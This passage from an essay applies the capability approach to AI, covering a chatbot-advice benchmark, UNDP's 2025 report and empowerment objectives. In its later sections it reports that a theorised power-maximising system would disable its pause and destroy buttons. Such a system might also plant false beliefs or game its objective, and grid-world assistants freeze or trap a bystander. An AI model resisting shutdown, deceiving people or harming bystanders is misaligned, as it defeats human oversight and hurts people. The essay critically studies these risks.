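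At that point, the audit seems easier to apply than a list of principles. Two auditors might never agree on whether the meal service respects autonomy, but they can find out how many patients own a freezer. The audit does not make it easier to decide how many excluded patients are too many, or whether the company should change its selection rule or give people freezers. The auditors must also decide which capabilities to examine, and Ratti and Graves simplify their example by considering only health. *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) would have the affected communities decide which capabilities a project should expand. This follows Sen's preference for public discussion and has the same weakness where people have learned to expect little.

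### Can people act on a chatbot's advice?

Conversion factors matter to advice as well as to products. The advice "go to the police" is useful only to someone who can do so safely. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, take such limits into account.

They wrote 400 messages from fictional people asking for help, based on situations that United Nations agencies and Human Rights Watch had documented in over 80 regions. The team never states what limits the person's options, but leaves clues. In one message, an Afghan girl watches her twin brother leave for class each morning. She is over twelve, so the Taliban bar her from school. In another, a girl in Tehran wants to send money to her family in Kabul, but "the mister" takes everything she earns. She is an undocumented child whom traffickers force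 to beg. The team wrote the messages by hand because AI-written drafts gave the constraint away, hid it too well or sounded like an outsider's account.

To check the messages, the team recruited 57 people from 37 countries, mostly through international student groups. Each person read messages from their own region, guessed who the writer was and what constrained them, and only then saw the intended background. They recognised the situation in 189 of 200 messages, or 94.5%. This is good evidence that the clues are sufficient, although they checked only half of the messages. International students may also know about bonded labour in their country without knowing how a bonded labourer would ask for help.

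Fifteen models answered all 400 messages, and another AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave each answer four scores from 1 to 5. The first score measures how well the model understood the person's situation. The second measures whether the person could do what the model recommended or, in London and Heidari's terms, whether the advice falls within the person's capability set. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this score "Capability", and the table below calls it feasibility. The last two scores measure how safe the advice is, physically and socially, with higher numbers for safer advice. The table shows seven of the models.

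| Model | Understanding | Feasibility | Drop | Physical safety | Social safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 5% | 3.48 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.18 | 3.63 | 13% | 3.08 | 2.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 13% | 2.99 | 2.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 23% | 3.05 | 3.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.87 | 2.92 | 25% | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 26% | 2.73 | 2.45 |
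| LFM2-24B | 2.11 | 1.51 | 28% | 2.19 | 1.62 |

All fifteen models scored lower on feasibility than on understanding, by 24% on average. For example, GPT-5.5 advised the girl in Tehran to approach the transit police, who would be more likely to detain than protect her. Gemini 3 Flash suggested that she negotiate with the man who takes her money. For a woman in Bangladesh whose husband rapes her, six models recommended the same legal aid organisation, but each gave a different phone number, and the organisation currently lists none of them.

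The direction of the gap matters more than its exact size, because a 4 for understanding and a 4 for feasibility may not be equally hard to earn. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly closed the gap, losing only 5%. This suggests that the problem is not a permanent limit of language models.

Safety has improved less than feasibility. No model averaged more than 3.08 across the two safety scores. GPT-6.1 Sol's advice was rated far more feasible than Kimi K2.6's but only slightly safer, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on feasibility but slightly lower on safety. The scoring may partly explain this. The judge rated safety using the full hidden background, so a model could lose points for a danger that nobody could have inferred from the message. The social score also penalises advice to put up with an unjust situation, even though doing so may sometimes be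 safest for the person asking.

The AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, is a further source of doubt because it is one of the fifteen models being tested, as is the second judge, GPT-5.5. Gemini did not rank itself first, but it might still share blind spots with the models it scored. On a sample of answers, it agreed well with human raters from the relevant regions, and GPT-5.5's scores were within one point of Gemini's 90% of the time.

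More fundamentally, HearsayBench measures the quality of advice, not changes in people's lives. Nobody in need received this advice, so the scores do not show whether people would have followed it, or whether a relative or a search engine would have advised them better. The messages are also all in English, and each answer responds to a single message.

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, came closer by asking users. Twelve people in the United States each researched a question about sexual or reproductive health with ChatGPT, Google Search and a simple scripted chatbot, and assessed how each tool affected the relevant capabilities. The same feature often helped one person and hindered another. Google's list of sources gave some participants a sense of control, while others found it too much to read. ChatGPT's confident tone led one participant to trust it against her better judgement,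 but another still wanted to check its sources. An average rating would hide these differences, but the study was too small to show how common they are. The sessions lasted about an hour, too short to see what anyone later did with the information.

### The UN's 2025 report on AI

UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025), that year's Human Development Report, applies the approach to national policy. In the report, the standard for judging AI is whether it expands people's choices and freedoms. The report makes three main recommendations. Governments should encourage firms to use AI to extend what workers can do instead of replacing them. They should steer AI research towards socially useful ends, partly through new benchmarks that measure AI's contribution to human development. They should invest in education and healthcare, for example by using AI to support health workers where expertise is scarce.

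Much of this would appeal to people who have never heard of Sen, but the capability approach has more influence on how UNDP treats access to technology. Live captions and automatic sign language translation can give disabled people more options, but only if they can afford and use them.

UNDP surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It asked how much control they felt they had over their lives, and how much they expected to have in five years as AI became part of daily life. Older people were more likely than younger ones to expect to lose control. These answers are forecasts, so UNDP would have to repeat the survey around 2030 to find out whether people's sense of control had changed.

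## Could an AI system be given human capability as its goal?

Some researchers want an AI system to try to increase people's control over their lives. Such a goal, called an empowerment objective, depends on how much a person can influence or achieve, and the system doesn't have to know what the person wants.

### Why not happiness, preferences or flourishing?

A system that maximised people's satisfaction scores could succeed by teaching them to expect less. This would not increase their capability, because a woman who has stopped wanting to leave her marriage is no more able to leave it than before.

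Developers of chatbots mostly rely on preferences instead. People compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In an assistance game, a more ambitious version of this approach, the system starts out unsure what a person wants and infers it from what they do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that people's goals change and that the same behaviour can fit different goals. If Clara, the older woman with the meal planner, buys ready meals every week, she may like them or she may find cooking too hard. *Position* (2026) argues that even coherent and legitimate preferences can drive a society towards dysfunction. It proposes a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values only above that minimum.

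Flourishing is another possible target. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should support people's health, relationships and sense of meaning as well as avoid harm. They warn that this becomes paternalistic if a system pushes everyone towards one idea of the good life, so they would let users and communities decide what the system optimises.

A meal planner with an empowerment objective can make it possible for Clara to cook for friends without predicting whether she will or judging whether she should. It still requires a great deal of knowledge about how people act when they have a particular goal and how the world responds.

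### How much freedom is in a set of options?

A system that maximises people's options has to quantify them. The simplest rule, which the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu analysed in 1990, is to count them. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) gives an example where counting goes wrong. One person has ten walking routes to work, and another has one walking route and one cycling route. Counting favours the first person by ten to two, but the second arguably has more freedom, because her options differ in ways that matter. If walking is too slow one morning, none of the first person's ten routes will help. Counting also doesn't work when there are infinitely many options, as when someone can divide a budget in any proportion.

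Economists' traditional rule, which values a set of options by its best option alone, has the opposite fault. Under that rule, the walker loses nothing if nine of her routes close, as long as her favourite stays open.

Fayard and colleagues propose a compromise that accounts for both the quality and the variety of a person's options. They first discard any option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For example, being able to hop to work on one leg adds nothing for someone who can walk. They then value the remaining options and use an adjustable curve to set how much the less valuable ones contribute. At one extreme only the best option matters, and at the other the range of options matters most. But this approach requires a value for every option, which an empowerment objective is supposed to do without.

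### Heitzig and Potham's objective

Heitzig and Potham, who took the idea partly from Sen, count goals instead of options and adjust the count for how reliably a person can attain each one. A goal is any condition of the world that somebody might want. For each goal g, the system estimates C(g), the chance that the person would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay:

C(g) = 1 if the goal already holds

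C(g) = γ × (the expected value of C(g) one step later) if it doesn't

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, and C(g) is 0 if everything ends without the goal being met. With γ = 0.9, a goal the person is sure to reach in three steps has a C of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes and habits and for what other people are likely to do, so it reflects conversion factors.

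A person's power is then

I = log2 ( sum of C(g)² over all possible goals )

The unit is the bit, and one bit is a free choice between two certain outcomes. Ignoring delay, someone who can attain either of two goals for certain scores log2(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Someone who has four goals and a 50% chance of attaining whichever she pursues scores log2(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Without the squares, both would score 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that an exponent above 1 follows from their axioms, one of which is that reliable options should count for more. They choose 2 partly for symmetry. With that exponent, a person who fully controls which of several outcomes occurs scores as far above zero as a person whose outcome is decided purely by chance scores below it.

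To combine different people's power, they use

P = −log2 ( sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people )

where ξ sets how strongly the formula favours the least powerful. Take ξ = 1. Two people with 2 bits each give 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P is 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, and P falls to about 0.68, although the total number of bits is the same. If both people have 1 bit and one of them loses it, no gain to the other can make up for the loss.

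This is one way of giving priority to whoever has least, a possibility that Sen mentioned in 1979. Oddly, a birth would count as a loss under the formula. One person with 2 bits gives a P of 2, and adding a second person who is just as powerful lowers it to 1. Heitzig and Potham work with a fixed population and expect difficulties over population ethics in larger settings.

The last steps combine P over time and across uncertain futures, with penalties for unevenness and risk. The system then favours actions that lead to higher scores, but doesn't always choose the one with the highest. Heitzig and Potham recommend this because their formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a system that fully maximised the score could sacrifice those aspects.

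### What would such a system do?

Heitzig and Potham derive some behaviour mathematically, in toy models with one person and very few possible actions. They have not tested a deployed system.

The first result concerns menu size. Suppose Clara picks the recipe she wants 88% of the time when there are two, and makes more mistakes as the menu grows. Their formula gives her a menu of six, because beyond that the extra mistakes outweigh the extra choice. A system that only counted options would keep adding recipes. Six may still be too many, because in this model Clara would then pick the recipe she wants only 60% of the time.

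The system would also ask people to confirm their commands. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, her discounted chance of getting what she wanted is 0.89 if the system obeys immediately and 0.96 if it asks once. Asking twice lowers the chance slightly, because the extra delay outweighs the benefit of the second check. For a similar reason, the system would make binding promises about its own behaviour, which let people plan around it.

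The most important result for safety is that the system sometimes disables the buttons that pause or destroy it. In the numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. A working pause button gives her one more bit, because she can choose whether the system runs. The system weighs that bit against the help she would lose during a pause, and it leaves the button working only if the chance that she presses it at each step is below about one in eleven. It disables the destroy button unless the chance of anyone pressing it is tiny, because its help would be lost permanently.

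The system accepts a pause in most cases but resists destruction. The reasoning behind this is worrying because the more people depend on the system, the less willing it is to let them stop it. In an approximate version of the result, doubling the help it provides halves the highest chance of a pause that it will tolerate. People may also want to stop a system because its model of the world is wrong, and then its estimate of what they would lose by stopping it is also wrong.

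Heitzig and Potham make other predictions that they haven't proved. They expect the system to follow useful social norms, divide resources fairly evenly, and withhold dangerous tools from people who would probably hurt themselves or others. It might acquire power of its own by accident, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about each other. If everyone would cooperate only because they wrongly expected everyone else to, the system could raise P by encouraging that false belief. London and Heidari would class that as deception, even if it helped people attain more of their goals.

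Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. This defence is weak because it assumes the formula is accurate, which is the point in doubt. They also suggest remedies, such as a penalty for leaving people with false beliefs, and call for independent researchers to look for failures.

### Experiments with a related objective

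The experiments so far use "empowerment", an older measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. In a fully predictable world, someone who can bring about eight different futures has 3 bits of empowerment. The measure covers only influence and includes no goals or values, unlike Sen's notion, which concerns functionings that people have reason to value.

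A person can have a lot of influence, measured in bits, and still be unable to achieve any of their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant makes all four goals attainable, which gives the person 3.7 bits of influence. Another blocks every goal but lets the person flip one of seven useless switches, or do nothing, at each step. These eight options give the person 3 bits of influence per step, or 9 bits in total. A system that maximised influence would act like the second assistant.

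The measure may work better on real tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train Empower, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Coding assistants often help at first but then go on to make decisions the programmer hasn't made. Empower's training method uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of a program is. The assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where the program could go several ways. Predictable code carries little information, so a programmer who doesn't have to type it can spend more of her effort on choices that shape the result.

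Eighteen people tried Empower and an untrained version of the same model that kept its suggestions short, without knowing which was which. 78% said they would rather use Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower also made fewer and shorter suggestions, so participants may have preferred it just because it interrupted them less.

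Simulations give some evidence against that explanation. Ellis and colleagues had another AI model play the programmer on 554 competition problems. For one of the assistant models they tested, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems with Empower as with the best alternative. The alternatives included assistants limited to very short suggestions. This is good evidence that the method makes a better coding assistant, but weak evidence about freedom in Sen's sense, because deciding how a program continues is a very small part of anyone's capability set.

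Empower has only one person to help. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how helping one person affects someone else nearby. Their Disempower-Grid is a set of simulated five-by-five grid worlds in which a user and a bystander try to reach their own targets while an assistant moves boxes for the user. In some worlds the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each level of the assistant's powers and trained the assistant either to increase the user's influence or to pursue the user's inferred goal. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less influence than under an assistant that acted at random.

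| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's influence | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range across both objectives is 27% to 96%, but the empowerment objective never exceeded 56%. The assistant that pursued the user's inferred goal reached 96%, and it learned to freeze the bystander whenever he got in the way. Yang and colleagues suspect that the empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze him because its calculations already treated his movements as random. The two objectives differed significantly only when the assistant could move any box. The comparison therefore favours empowerment over inferred preferences in the setting where the assistant was most powerful and a mistake would matter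 most.

Empowerment assistants still harmed the bystander. One moved onto his target and stayed there, and another left him trapped in a corner because freeing him did not help the user. The percentages measure how often the bystander lost influence, but not how much he lost. Simple programs that never adapted to the assistant simulated the people.

One remedy is to include the bystander's influence in the assistant's goal. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of both people's influence, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where the original assistant had harmed him, and there was no significant change in the rest. The user reached fewer targets as a result. Heitzig and Potham's P also includes everybody, so the same conflict would arise, and the value of ξ would determine how it was resolved.

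### Which freedoms count?

The main objection to all these measures is that they are neutral between goals. Sen and Nussbaum care about freedoms that people have reason to value. Heitzig and Potham instead make it an axiom that power depends only on how attainable a person's goals are, so the freedom to become a hitman counts as much as the freedom to become a nurse.

A system following their formula would rarely help the hitman, because his victims would lose nearly all their power and P gives most weight to people who have little. The system could reject many harmful freedoms this way without a list of good and bad ones.

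The formula handles trivial freedoms much worse. If each route to work is a separate goal, ten walking routes give 3.3 bits, while one walking route and one cycling route give 1 bit, so the formula has the same problem as counting options. A wider choice of paint colours could also fully compensate a person for losing the vote. The formula limits trade-offs between people but allows any trade-off within one person's life, which Nussbaum's thresholds forbid. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the count is distorted when some goals have many more variations than others. They suggest, among other things, making every possible state of the world a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the system's model divides the world into states.

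In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) give two reasons not to make Nussbaum's list of capabilities an AI system's goal. Such a list is hard to compile, and a system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. To protect affiliation, for example, it would have to recognise humiliation. Their own measure of human power mostly requires the system to know which actions lead to which results.

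This is a fair reason for caution, but it is weaker than it looks. The best scores in HearsayBench suggest that language models already understand a good deal about people's situations. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the set of possible goals from what language models have learned, so their method also needs some understanding of meaning. Somebody's values still enter through the choice of goals, where they are harder to see than in a published list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a system could game that choice to raise its score, and they don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective on its own.

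The formula could give some goals more weight than others. Heitzig and Potham suggest basing the weights on what a person probably wants, which would move the system back towards inferring preferences. Weights based on Nussbaum's list of capabilities would bring it closer to the capability approach, but a wider choice of paint colours could still make up for losing the vote unless the formula also set a minimum threshold for each capability.

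Even a perfect measure of people's options would not show whether they act on their own values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, defines empowerment as having accurate beliefs, making value judgements that are really one's own and acting on them. Someone who cares about a forest but is short of time might let a chatbot write her comment to a public consultation, and the comment might not express what she values. She could still have written it herself, so a count of her options would show no loss.

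Heitzig and Potham also describe a more modest use of their formula, in which a system helping a particular person could take no action that would lower total human power in the long run. Errors in measuring that power would then do less damage, because the system would no longer be trying to maximize the measured total. But this limit might not make the system easier to shut down, since leaving the destroy button switched on could count as lowering human power.
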